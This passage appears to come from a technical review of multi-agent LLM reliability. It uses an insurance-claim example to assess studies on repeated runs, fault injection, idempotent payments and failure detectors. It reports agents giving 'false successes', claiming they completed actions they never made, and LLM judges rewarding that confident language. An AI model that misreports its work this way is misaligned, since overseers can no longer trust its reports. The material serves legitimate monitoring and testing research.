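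Most models scored close to 1 for fault robustness, which conflicts with the results of other fault-injection studies. The scores may be high because the test was mild. In the published pseudocode, the program that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%, of the faults would reach the agent. Since the program selects 20% of calls for a fault, the agent would see a fault in about 2% of its calls. About 90% of the faults were also explicit errors such as timeouts and refused connections, so the high scores are little evidence of robustness to silent faults.

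The study has other limits, most of which Rabanser and colleagues list. The two sets of tasks cover only a small part of what agents do, and the researchers used only one agent program for each set. The LLM judge can make mistakes, and other researchers might reasonably choose or weigh the measures differently. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero where the model allowed it. Agents in normal use often run at higher temperatures and may be less reliable. The group also corrected an error in how an earlier preprint calculated outcome consistency, so figures quoted from that version may be wrong.

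Rabanser and colleagues argue that more capable models would make separate measures of reliability redundant only if they reached perfect accuracy, and current models are far from it. Until then, one model may fail on a fixed set of tasks that engineers can repair or avoid, while another with the same accuracy may fail unpredictably. This argument is convincing for agents that fail on a fifth of their tasks, but outcome consistency is less informative for very accurate agents. An agent with a 99% chance of success on every claim would score 0.96 but still mishandle about 100 claims in 10,000.

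### Combining repetition, rewording and faults

The Princeton group changed one condition at a time, but in practice an oddly worded claim may arrive on a day when the database is slow. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested such combinations with a "reliability surface", R(k, ε, λ), which is the average pass^k when the tester rewords tasks with strength ε and injects faults with intensity λ. A program checks the final state of the system, so an agent may take a different route to the same result.

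Gupta used 20 simulated tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online retail. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1% with moderate rewording alone. It fell to 84.0% when about one tool call in six also failed, so an insurer that tested only rewording would have missed the further drop of 4.1 percentage points.

ReliabilityBench is more useful as a plan for a test than for its exact numbers, which deserve little weight. Gupta tested two models that are now old and ran each combination only twice per task. The finding that rate limits, where a service refuses requests that come too fast, do the most damage rests on 80 runs per type of fault. Five runs failed with rate limits alone, compared with three with a mixture of faults. Some percentages, including the 84.0%, do not correspond to a whole number of runs in the design Gupta describes. The claim that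 single-run scores overestimate reliability by 20 to 40% also does not follow from the published results.

### Does divergence between runs predict failure?

All these tests need someone who knows the correct result. Monitoring would take much less work if disagreement between runs revealed failures without an answer key. Yagubyan (2026) tested this in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* by running six models ten times each on 19 office tasks. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same request, so any difference between runs came from the model.

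Yagubyan's tool-sequence similarity depends only on the names of the tools and their order, and it has the same formula as Princeton's measure of trajectory by order. Argument consistency is the number of parameter values that two runs share, divided by the number of distinct values across both. If two payment calls have the same customer and amount but different reasons, they share two of four distinct values and score 0.5.

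Across 1,140 traces, average tool-sequence similarity was 0.87 and argument consistency was 0.69. Where a model's tool sequences for a task were very similar, 90.2% of its runs were correct, compared with 61.2% where they were less similar. Argument consistency was not significantly related to correctness. When two runs diverged, 60% of the time they did so within the first two calls, so Yagubyan recommends comparing those calls with a reference run.

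Part of the link between similarity and success comes from the scoring, which counted a run as wrong if it skipped a required tool call. Skipping a call also made the run different from the others. The tasks took only about two or three calls on average, so the first two calls made up most of a run. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) gives a direct reason to doubt the recommendation. With four models, 100 tasks and ten runs of each, agreement at the second step predicted failure with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.60. Agreement between final answers did better, at 0.62 to 0.78, but comparing answers requires several finished runs.

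Disagreement may also show that a task is difficult without showing which run is going wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites an earlier predictor that reached an AUROC of 0.84 on software tasks before the agent started, using only properties of the task. Some of what looks like a warning from a run may therefore be information that was available beforehand. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. Runs that left the usual path of tools were more likely to fail. The paper claims that leaving the path causes the failure, but this assumes that nothing else, such as an earlier misunderstanding, caused both.

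These signals would not have helped much with the insurance claim. The intake agent called the right tools in the right order, so comparing tool names would have shown nothing unusual. Its fault was in the arguments of call 9, and variation in arguments proved harmless in Yagubyan's tasks. Comparing arguments across runs could have revealed the missing exclusions, but only if the agent had included them in other runs.

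### How many clean runs are enough?

When every run in a test succeeds, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that this does not show the true success rate is 100%. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate compatible with n straight successes at 95% confidence. Since ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, that limit is about 3/n.

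A claim that a workflow fails less than once in 1,000 runs therefore needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. For the insurer's 60-call workflow, that would be 180,000 tool calls. If one run failed, the insurer would need about 4,700 runs in total to support the same claim.

Small tests leave far more uncertainty. Five clean runs of a task are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45% on that task (calculated with the exact formula, because the approximation is too rough for so few runs). *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran each of 507 business tasks 20 times, which is unusually thorough, but even 20 clean runs only lower that limit to 14% for a single task.

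The number of different claims in the 3,000 runs also matters. Suppose the insurer tests 100 different claims 30 times each. All runs of a claim share its difficulty, and *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) points out that repeated runs may also share a prompt template or cached data. If the agent always fails on claims with some rare feature, and none of the 100 has it, repeating them will not reveal the failure. For that kind of failure, the insurer has only 100 independent observations, so up to about 3% of its future claims could still go wrong every time.

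A run also counts as clean only if someone has compared its result with the correct one, since a silent failure would otherwise be counted as a success. If the check catches only 80% of failures, the insurer needs 3,750 passing runs instead of 3,000.

Test results may also become invalid when the system changes, so Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that any change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow calls for new tests of the parts it affects. Few organisations could do 3,000 runs after every change, so they will have to decide how much failure to tolerate, which engineers call an error budget. A smaller test can still reveal large drops in reliability. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares two settings by counting the tasks that an agent solved on every run under only the first setting and those it solved on every run under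 only the second, then tests whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

### What single-agent tests leave unknown about teams

Most of these tests use a single agent. Rabanser and colleagues list team reliability as a question for future research, including when agents amplify one another's errors and how a group should combine answers from unreliable members.

A team's success rate depends on how often its agents fail on the same tasks, as well as on each agent's own success rate. Suppose each of the insurer's four agents succeeds on 95% of claims when tested alone. The workflow would succeed on about 81% of claims (0.95^4) if their failures were independent, and on 95% if all four failed on the same claims. Pan and colleagues cite evidence that agents built on the same model tend to fail together, and they advise against multiplying the agents' separate success rates without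 evidence that the failures are independent.

Both figures also assume that each agent does as well in the team as it did alone. The coverage agent might handle every flood claim correctly in a test that supplied the whole policy, then wrongly approve one in the real workflow because the intake agent had left out the exclusions. Repeating a test of the coverage agent alone would not reveal that failure.

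The insurer would therefore have to repeat the complete workflow and check the final payments. It could also save the handoffs from those runs and give each one to the later agents several times. Differences between runs with the same handoff would come from the later agents, and any additional variation between handoffs would come from what the earlier agents passed on.

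## Tests that inject faults

Repeated runs reveal only the faults that happen to occur during the test. If the insurer's intake agent dropped the exclusions from one policy in 500, a test of 100 claims would have an 82% chance of missing the fault. In fault injection, a tester deletes the exclusions on purpose instead of waiting for the fault to occur, then watches what the later agents do with the incomplete policy. The tester knows when the fault began, so they can measure the detection delay. The result does not show how often the fault would occur on its own.

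### How an injection test works

The tester first chooses a boundary, a point where something passes between an agent and the rest of the system. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes llmmas-otel, a tool that wraps an existing workflow and can inject faults at three kinds of boundary.

| Boundary | Faults the tool can inject | Example in a household claim |
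|---|---|---|
| Message between agents | Delay, loss, truncation | The coverage agent receives half of the case file |
| Tool call | Delay, timeout, missing tool, malformed result | The policy database does not answer |
| Model call | Delay, timeout, rate limit, network error, malformed response | The payment agent's model returns unreadable text |

According to Zhou and colleagues, two other tools extend this range. AgentChaos alters the responses that a model's provider returns, so an agent may act on text that its model never produced. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) includes message faults in a broader classification of what can go wrong in a multi-agent system.

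The tester also decides how long the fault lasts. Iannillo and colleagues distinguish three types: permanent faults, which recur on every call until someone repairs the cause; transient faults, which disappear on their own; and intermittent faults, which come and go in bursts. The choice can decide the result, because an agent that simply retries every failed call will look robust if the test injects only transient faults but will fail if they are permanent.

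Each faulty run needs a control run with the same task, model and arrangement of agents. The control run should use the same test software, with the fault switched off, because the software itself could slow the agents down or change their behaviour. Iannillo and colleagues also ran every task without the software and found no significant difference in scores.

Next, the tester has to confirm that the fault occurred. Zhou and colleagues scheduled 16,200 runs with faults in their main experiment and excluded 318 that ended before reaching the chosen boundary. In the experiment by Iannillo and colleagues, 55 of the 450 runs meant to include a fault never did, in 29 cases because the agent made no tool call. These 55 runs scored much better than the others, so a tester who counted them as successful recoveries would overestimate the agents' robustness.

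Zhou and colleagues take the faulty runs whose matching clean runs succeeded and calculate the share that failed. If 90 clean runs succeed and 27 of the matching faulty runs fail, the loss is 30%. This measure can overstate the fault's effect when an agent is inconsistent. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every run would show a loss of 20% even if the fault did nothing. Repeating the clean runs would show how much of the loss is ordinary variation.

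Even a fault that changes no content can have a large effect. Seyedghorban and colleagues delayed a single step by one second and measured the increase in total run time. A small demonstration with two agents took about 1.05 seconds longer after a delayed model call and 1.3 seconds longer after a delayed message. In ChatDev, a software-development system whose agents hold longer conversations, the average increases were 48 and 59 seconds. The medians were only 13.9 and 6.6 seconds, so a few runs account for much of the average. Some of the extra time could also be ordinary variation, since ChatDev's conversations differ from run to run.

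### Agents whose tools have broken

Iannillo and colleagues built MCP-Injector, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and requires no changes to either. It works with tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. The program can return an error, corrupt a result slightly or severely, change its data type, delay it or withhold it.

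To choose a realistic mix of these faults, they collected 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public repositories of MCP tools. A language model classified 14,829 of the threads as describing a failure or possible failure. From these threads, the researchers derived a mix of 91.3% permanent, 8.0% intermittent and 0.75% transient faults.

These shares measure the faults that people report, which differ from those that agents encounter. Someone whose call times out once and then works on a retry has little reason to tell the developers, who could hardly reproduce the problem anyway. Users are more likely to report a tool that fails every time. Suppose users met ten transient faults for every permanent one, but reported half of the permanent faults and only one in 200 of the transient ones. Permanent faults would then make up 91% of the reports. Iannillo and colleagues therefore call their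 mix a stress profile. They say its shape agrees with a study of 520 software faults from NASA missions, but only 61.4% of those faults were easily reproducible.

The experiment had 1,350 runs. It covered 25 tasks, two models, three agent frameworks and three conditions (without MCP-Injector, with it but no faults, and with faults), with three runs of each combination. An LLM judge rated the finished runs. With faults, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

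Only 30 of the 450 runs with faults failed to finish, but among runs that finished both with and without faults, the score still fell by 57%. The most common outcome was a complete answer of much lower quality. Agents also kept working longer after wrong data than after errors. When a tool permanently returned wrong content, the average run received 7.5 faulty results, compared with 4.2 when the tool returned an error each time. This makes sense because a corrupted result looks like a success, so the agent has no reason to stop.

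The drop in the score is less surprising given how the faults worked. MCP-Injector usually drew one fault at the first tool call, and a permanent fault then affected every later call to every tool. Most agents therefore had no working tools throughout the run, so neither retrying nor switching tools could help. The number of faults in a run also had no clear relation to its score, because the tools had already failed at the first call. The typical faulty run had only two tool calls, so the experiment provides little evidence about how an error develops over 60 calls.

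The scoring also penalised some sensible behaviour. One agent scored zero on every measure after it reported that it could not reach its map tool and offered to try another approach. Another ignored its unit-conversion tool, calculated everything from memory and scored 9.3 for task completion. An insurer would much prefer that a coverage agent that cannot read the policy report the problem than answer from memory. A score that separated honest refusals from confident wrong answers would be more useful for monitoring.

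The two models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, have about 20 and 120 billion parameters. The larger one kept no larger share of its normal score when faults occurred, with an estimated difference of −0.009 (95% interval −0.39 to 0.37). Agents kept only about 40% of their score overall, so an interval this wide could include a sizeable advantage for either model. The larger model also finished fewer of the runs with faults (91.1% against 95.6%), but about half of this gap existed without faults. The result is good reason not to assume that a bigger model will cope better with broken tools, but it is not strong evidence that size makes no difference.

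Iannillo and colleagues suspect the framework around the model matters more. Agents in LangChain lost about 4.3 points, and those in the other two frameworks lost 0.8 to 0.9 points more. Only one of these differences was statistically significant, and barely so.

### The apparent conflict with the Princeton results

Rabanser and colleagues concluded from the high fault robustness scores that models "handle genuine technical failures gracefully". That seems incompatible with the 60% drop in the score in the other experiment, but the two experiments tested very different situations.

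| | Rabanser and colleagues | Iannillo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 15 commercial models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 | Two open-weight models |
| Duration of faults | Transient | Permanent for 99.5% of the faults that occurred |
| Calls affected | About 2%, according to the pseudocode | Every call in most runs |
| Scoring | Task passed or failed | Judge's score from 0 to 10, with 0 for an unfinished run |
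| Performance kept | Close to 100% for most models | About 40% |

The difference in how many runs had faults could explain most of the gap. If 2.1% of calls fail, a run of ten calls has about a 19% chance of including at least one fault. An agent that failed every run with a fault would still keep 81% of its normal accuracy, and one that recovered in half of those runs would keep about 90%. In the other experiment, 88% of runs had at least one fault, and recovery was usually impossible.

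The difference in scoring probably explains less. Runs that met a fault in MCP-Injector scored 2.72 on average, which would be a failure under most pass marks. The difference in models is harder to rule out, because neither team tested the strongest current models against permanent faults. But most models, small and large, scored similarly on the Princeton test, so it was probably too easy to separate them.

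The Princeton paper's text describes the agent as retrying failed calls, but its pseudocode does not, so it is unclear whether the agents handled the faults themselves. If they had to deal with faults in 20% of their calls, their high scores would be good evidence that they handle transient errors well, but still weak evidence about permanent faults. To find out how well agents handle each kind, someone would have to run the same models through both and score them in the same way. An insurer can do this for its own workflow by making the policy database fail once in some runs and permanently in others.

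### Faults in messages between agents

MCP-Injector tested single agents. Zhou and colleagues interfered with the messages inside teams, in more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, including website administration, software repair and office work. They used three models and the three arrangements introduced in the first section, which they call sequential, hierarchical and flat.

The tests injected faults when an agent requested work, when a tool returned its result, and when a worker handed its evidence to the agent that would check it or make the decision. Some messages disappeared or arrived too late. Others arrived with missing fields, with altered content or in an outdated version. Of the 15,882 faults that reached their target, 80.2% ended in a failed task.

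The most useful finding for monitoring concerns the failures that raised no alarm. Among 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 20.7% were silent. The rate depended heavily on the type of fault:

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Fields missing from the message | 76.2% |
| Altered content | 26.3% |
| Outdated message | 10.0% |
| Lost request for work | 2.3% |
| Lost or late handoff of evidence | 0% |

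A lost message usually stops an agent's work, which an ordinary timeout can detect, but a message with missing fields lets the work continue. An alarm that detects only lost messages would therefore miss most failures from missing fields, which made up 69.6% of all silent failures.

The percentages depend on what counts as a failure. For some tasks, Zhou and colleagues required both a correct answer and delivered evidence that supported it. In the example from the first section, where the verifier accepted a message without three required fields, the final answer was correct, but the run failed because nothing the later agents received could justify it. This standard is sensible for an insurer, which may have to defend its decisions, but it leads to more silent failures than a test of answers alone would.

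### When a second route helps

The flat arrangement succeeded in 53.0% of faulty runs, compared with 3.3% for the sequential arrangement and 3.2% for the hierarchical one. The difference comes from its extra branch, which still carried a copy of the evidence to the deciding agent when Zhou and colleagues removed the message from worker to verifier. The flat arrangement's success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than either alternative's for this fault, and about 42 points higher when they altered the evidence on its way to the verifier.

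The advantage disappears when the fault happens before the routes divide. If the worker never receives its instructions, it produces no evidence for either route to carry. If a tool's result is already wrong when it reaches the worker, both routes carry the same mistake. For these earlier faults, success rates in the three arrangements differed by less than one percentage point.

The overall figure of 53.0% therefore depends heavily on the choice of faults. Five of the six fault types in the main experiment struck the one handoff that the extra branch bypasses. In a test that mainly removed requests, the three arrangements would probably have been about equally fragile. The result is also not evidence for flat groups in general, since this design is a sequence with one additional connection.

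The extra branch also did little to reduce silent failures. In matched runs with complete records, total failures fell from 94.6% of runs in the sequential arrangement to 32.1% in the flat one, but silent failures fell only from 17.6% to 16.6%. More than half of the remaining failures were silent. A second copy can replace one that is lost, but when the first arrives incomplete, an agent has to notice that the two copies differ and choose the right one.

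Some workflows give agents another chance to get lost data without an extra branch. In website administration, agents read pages repeatedly, so a lost page might soon appear again. Zhou and colleagues examined 110 runs of this kind in which a tool's result went missing. The agents received a later copy of the data in 82 runs and succeeded in 74 of them. All 28 runs without a later copy failed.

Using a better model helped much less than adding a second route for the evidence. On a matched set of faulty runs, changing the model rescued at most 4.5% of the runs that had failed, while changing to the flat arrangement rescued 19.3% to 27.0%. A model cannot reconstruct evidence it never received, at least when that evidence is specific to the case.

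### The missing exclusions

The omission at call 9 of the insurance claim resembles the fault with the highest silent rate, a readable message that lacks a field. To test for it, the insurer could delete the exclusions from the case file after call 9, let the other agents continue, and compare the payments with those in matched clean runs. It should use claims in which an exclusion matters, because the other claims would be paid correctly even without the exclusions and make the workflow look safer than it is.

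The second route has to begin at the policy database because the case file is already incomplete, so adding a branch from the case file to the payment agent would not help. The coverage agent or the payment agent could fetch the original policy again, which requires one more call.

The insurer could also make the exclusions field compulsory, with "none" as an allowed value. A simple program could then distinguish an incomplete case file from a policy without exclusions, and reject the incomplete file. Zhou and colleagues tested a similar defence, which checks incoming evidence and fetches it again if something is missing. It raised success from 55.6% to 100% when fields were missing. Fetching the evidence again only after a failed check saved two web requests in each clean run.

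That saving is risky because if the intake agent writes "none" instead of leaving the field empty, the check passes and no agent fetches the policy. For a payment of €8,400, always doing a second reading before call 58 seems worth one extra call.

The source of the second reading matters too. In a test that Zhou and colleagues repeated 18 times, they corrupted the evidence at its first handoff. A sequential team with the defence succeeded every time, but it failed every time when the replacement evidence was also corrupted. In their tests, the sender had a correct version and the fault occurred in transit. The insurer's intake agent wrote the incomplete version itself, so asking it to resend the case file would return the same gap. An injected deletion reproduces what the coverage agent receives, but not the cause.

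### Payments whose outcome is unknown

Suppose the insurer's agents now have a valid claim. The payment agent sends the money at call 58, but the reply gets lost. The agent sees a timeout, which looks the same whether or not the payment went through. If it tries again, it may pay twice. If it assumes success, the customer may receive nothing. If it stops, someone has to find out whether the customer was paid.

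Engineers have long made second attempts safe by making operations idempotent, which means that repeating a request has no further effect. Setting a claim's status to "paid" is already idempotent, but sending €8,400 is not. The payment service can make the transfer idempotent by accepting a unique key for each payment. If it receives a key it has already processed, it returns the earlier result without sending more money.

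In a read-back check, the agent or the program around it looks in the payment records before repeating a payment to see whether the money has already gone out. This doesn't require support for keys, but the records have to be up to date.

In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested both ideas with prerecorded model responses and a simulated service. When replies were lost or late, three simple configurations each repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials, and a configuration with full protection never did. In the simple configurations' other 34 trials, the service accepted the change only from a particular starting state, so it rejected the second request.

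Xu then kept the keys and the action log but switched off the step that checks the service's records after a fault. No action happened twice, but in every observed trial the system could not determine whether the action had happened. With the step switched on, it resolved every case. The insurer would therefore need both the keys, which prevent a double payment, and the records check, which is the only way for the agent to determine whether to close the claim.

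The fully protected configuration handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one, and it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved when it could not save its evidence of them. Xu is the sole author of the preprint and also built the service and the unprotected configurations. The hundred trials reuse only 12 cases, so the counts are better evidence of how the mechanisms work than of rates elsewhere.

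In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) tested read-back checks with a live model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, in a simulator. In one task the agent activated a customer's account and sent a welcome message, and in the other it recorded an invoice. The protected agent checked the state of the system before any retry and sent a key with each request. At the highest fault level, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 72% to 20% in the first task and from 76% to 20% in the second.

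The comparison is biased in favor of the protected agent, because the other agent was instructed to retry without checking and to leave out the keys. Each figure also comes from only 25 runs. Mansoor and colleagues describe the reduction in duplicates as significant in all six settings, but their table gives p-values slightly above 0.05 for two of them.

A smaller comparison suggests that checking helps more than retrying. An agent that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs, compared with 72% for one that checked and then retried if necessary, and 58% for one that retried without checking. The first two figures are too close to rank, but they provide no evidence that automatic retries are worth the risk for payments.

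The remaining 20% of duplicates may have occurred because the simulator sometimes showed the agent an old state of the system, in which a completed action had not yet appeared. A check at that moment would find nothing and allow a retry. The check could return "unknown" as a third answer, and the insurer could then make the agent wait or pass the claim to a person.

Keys can fail similarly if they change between attempts. Mansoor and colleagues compute theirs from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time window. If a second agent takes over the payment, or the first agent rewords the reason for it, the new request gets a new key and the service treats it as a new payment. A multi-agent workflow should create the key from stable values, such as the claim number and instalment, and save it before the first attempt.

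The insurer can test all this by letting a payment through and deleting the reply. It should count the payments in the bank's records, because the agent's report could overstate or understate the number. A measure of success can also miss duplicates. In Mansoor and colleagues' customer task, the protected agent succeeded in all 25 runs at the highest fault level, although a fifth of those runs contained a duplicate action. The test of success checked the account's status and activation time but did not count the messages. Even if idempotency ensures that the insurer pays only once, the payment would still be wrong if the policy excluded the flood.

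## Detectors that judge whether a run has failed

In a fault-injection test, the tester knows which runs contain a fault, but the insurer does not know this when its agents settle real claims. It would need a detector, a program that reads a run and estimates the probability that the run has failed or will fail.

### Signals a monitor can read

A detector can only use what the system records. In the table, a "write" is a call that changes data, and activations are the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text.

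| Signal | What it can reveal | In the flood claim |
|---|---|---|
| Tool errors | A call that did not work | None |
| Retries and repeated calls | An agent that is stuck | None |
| Run length | A run that took an unusual course | 60 calls, which is normal |
| Missing handoff fields | An incomplete message between agents | Call 9 has no exclusions |
| Claims without a matching write | An agent that reports a change it never made | None, since the payment did go out |
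| Final state of the system | A wrong or missing record | A payment of €8,400 that looks like any other |
| Activations | An unusual state inside the model | Unavailable if the insurer rents its model |

Only the missing field stands out, and only to a program that checks for exclusions. The other signals can also mislead. For example, if the payment agent fetched the original policy again as a precaution before paying, this would count as a repeated call.

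The final state is usually the strongest evidence because it does not depend on anything the agents wrote. Test suites such as tau-bench compare it with a known correct state. For a new claim, the insurer has no known correct state, so it can only check particular facts, such as whether a payment an agent reported is in the bank's records.

### How AUROC measures a detector

Most detectors give each run a suspicion score. AUROC measures how often a failed run scores higher than a successful one. Suppose three failed runs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four successful runs score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The failed run scores higher in nine of the 12 possible pairs (four with the score of 0.9, three with 0.6 and two with 0.3), so the AUROC is 9/12, or 0.75. A detector with an AUROC below 0.5 tends to give successful runs higher suspicion scores than failed ones.

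To raise alerts, the insurer also has to choose a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, this detector flags two of the three failed runs, a recall of 67%, and one of the four successful runs, a false-alarm rate of 25%. Two of its three alerts are real, so its precision is 67%. If there were 400 successful runs instead of four, with the same spread of scores, the AUROC, recall and false-alarm rate would stay the same. But there would be 100 false alarms and still only two real alerts, so precision would fall to 2%.

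### Why LLM judges miss false successes

The usual way to monitor agents at scale is to have an LLM judge read each trace. Advani tested such judges on 9,876 published runs of tau2-bench, a successor to tau-bench with customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Of these, 1,730 had failed. He identified false successes by searching the agent's last message for phrases that claim a completed action. A manual check of 200 failures agreed with this method in 91.5% of cases.

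False successes made up 45% of the failures in the airline tasks and 48% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. Such checks may well discourage or expose false claims. But the telecom tasks also differ from the others in other ways and produced only 15 false successes, so Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis.

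Advani tried five judges with five kinds of instruction and gave some of them the full task specification. None exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 at separating false successes from real ones. The best result, 0.640, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the agent's last message. With the message included, the same judge scored 0.576. The full specification did not help this judge.

The judges seem to have treated confident language as evidence that the work was done. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated runs that claimed success as 0.27 to 0.36 more complete than runs that admitted failure, whatever the actual outcome. When Advani compared false successes with honest failures, the judges' AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.30, so they usually rated the honest failures as more suspicious. An insurer that relied on such a judge would spend its reviewers' time on agents that had already reported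 a problem.

A much simpler program did better, with an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. It weights each word or pair of words by how often it appears in a run and how rare it is in other runs, and a standard classifier learns which weights are associated with false success. A neural network with 184 million parameters achieved the same AUROC.

This classifier learns vocabulary and does not verify anything, so it needs labelled examples from the domain where it will be used. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to about 0.69. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain raised it to between 0.79 and 0.83. If 1% of the insurer's claims ended in false success, it would have to check 5,000 to 10,000 claims to find 50 to 100 examples. It would probably have to repeat this periodically,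 since a classifier that Advani trained on runs from 2024 scored only 0.73 on newer ones.

Advani also reports that if each method flags 10% of runs for review, the classifier finds 72% of false successes and the best judge finds 13%. These results are not directly comparable, because the published recall and precision imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and about 45% of the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, a judge that flags 10% of runs can find at most 22% of the false successes. False-alarm rates are a fairer comparison, at about 5% for the classifier and 8% for the judge. The classifier is still far ahead, but its 72% is probably too high for new tasks. The published figures imply an AUROC of about 0.9 or more, which the classifier reached only when the training and test runs shared tasks.

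Advani's classifier reached an AUROC of 0.95 on AppWorld, a set of tasks with personal apps, but this result is less useful than it looks. The classifier was separating false successes from failures in which the agent had written "fail" in a database field, and a monitor could read that field directly. The test contained no real successes, so it didn't measure whether the classifier can distinguish false successes from real ones, which is the difficult problem.

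### Reading the model's internal state

If an agent's words are misleading, the model's activations might be more informative. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested this on SILENT-Bench, a collection of runs that they built from tau-bench's airline and retail tasks. Their detector needs no examples of failure. It records the activations h just before each action and calculates their mean μ and standard deviation σ over successful runs. For each step of a new run, it then computes the distance

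z = ‖(h − μ)/σ‖ / √d,

where d is the number of activations. The run's score is its largest z, so a single unusual step is enough to make a run suspicious.

The main test had 660 runs by a small Llama model, of which only 64 succeeded.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activations | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Detector of repeated calls | 0.670 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Similarity of the text to that of successful runs | 0.551 |
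| LLM judge | 0.433 |

The judge, a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, labeled 99% of the runs as failures. Since 90% of the runs had failed, its labels would have been about 90% accurate, even though it could not distinguish failed runs from successful ones. Naagarajan and Streif explain its low AUROC by noting that a successful run can end with the same polite handoff to a human as a failed one. The result comes from one model with one set of instructions, so it adds only a little to Advani's broader evidence.

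Activations performed best, but counting steps came close, and their 95% intervals overlap (0.708 to 0.857 for activations and 0.652 to 0.777 for step counts). Correcting for transcript length lowered the AUROC of the activations to 0.679, so they partly reflect how long a run was.

Many of the failures in SILENT-Bench are also less hidden than a false success, because the agent often gives up and passes the customer to a human. When Naagarajan and Streif left out every run with a tool error, 73 failures and 62 successes remained, including some from an earlier set of runs. On these, the activations had an AUROC of 0.624, with an interval from 0.523 to 0.720. That is only modestly better than guessing, and it is the figure relevant to the insurer because the flood claim would belong in this group.

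The insurer could use this method only if it ran an open model itself, since companies that host models for customers do not normally give access to their activations. It would also have to recalibrate the detector for each type of work and after each change of agent. Naagarajan and Streif did not test it on long multi-agent workflows.

In the same study, text similarity had an AUROC of 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer, but only 0.547 when an open model did, with the same agent and tasks. A detector that reads the conversation may partly be measuring how one particular model plays a customer, so results from tests with simulated customers should be treated with caution.

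### An accuracy of 98%

Pathak, Kumar and colleagues at IBM (2025) report much better results than these in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*. They collected traces from a stock-market assistant with three agents and a research and writing assistant with nine, then computed 16 features of each trace, such as the number of steps, tokens and tool calls. XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, classified 98% of the stock-market runs and 95% of the research runs correctly. A method that learned only from normal runs reached 96% and 90%.

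The labels explain much of this success. Pathak and colleagues labeled a run anomalous if it contained an error status, left the path an expert had defined, or used any agent or tool more than once. The most informative features included the total number of steps and the number of distinct steps. When the total is higher, a step was repeated, so a detector with both numbers can almost reconstruct part of the label. This is useful for finding wasteful runs, but it has little to do with whether the answer was right. A run in which an agent read the policy twice to be careful would be labeled anomalous. The flood claim would be labeled normal if it followed the expected path and used no tool twice, because the labels did not cover missing details in the output.

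Accuracy also depends on the balance of classes. Anomalies made up 62% of the stock-market runs, so a program that called every run anomalous would have been 62% accurate. In a workflow where 2% of runs fail, a program that never raised an alert would be 98% accurate. Accuracy figures from data with such different class balances cannot be compared with each other or with an AUROC.

In the stock-market test, XGBoost missed 13 of the 438 anomalies, and the method that learned only from normal runs missed the same 13 and three more. These misses are the most relevant result for silent failures. According to Pathak and colleagues, the difficult cases tended to be short runs that had strayed from the expected path without any error or repetition, so the high accuracy came mostly from failures that were easy to see.

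### Evidence before, during and after a run

A detector may do badly because its method is weak or because the record lacks the evidence it needs. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors on the information available before, partway through and after a run to try to separate these explanations.

Before a run, a detector can examine only the configuration, meaning the agents' instructions and tools. CatchBench uses 1,187 configurations to test whether detectors can identify tools that an agent's job does not require. For the insurer, this could be a tool that lets its intake agent make payments. Flagging every tool gives an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.60. Simple rules score 0.65 and an LLM judge scores 0.70, so neither improves much on flagging everything.

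One of the six sources of configurations had a flaw like the one in IBM's labels. The tool the agent needed always came first in the list, so a rule that kept the first tool and flagged the rest got a perfect score without using the tools' names. Zhao and colleagues found this flaw in their own data and reported it. It is a good reason to check how the labels behind any very high score were obtained.

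CatchBench tests detectors on the first 25%, 50% and 75% of a run's trace, and then on all of it. The best average AUROC across the four was 0.818 on SWE-Gym, a set of software-repair tasks, and 0.645 on tau-bench. These averages include the finished trace, so they overstate how well the detectors work as early warnings. On the finished trace alone, the best supervised detector reached 0.828 on SWE-Gym, and the best score on tau-bench was 0.665. The kind of task therefore affected scores much more than seeing the rest of the run did.

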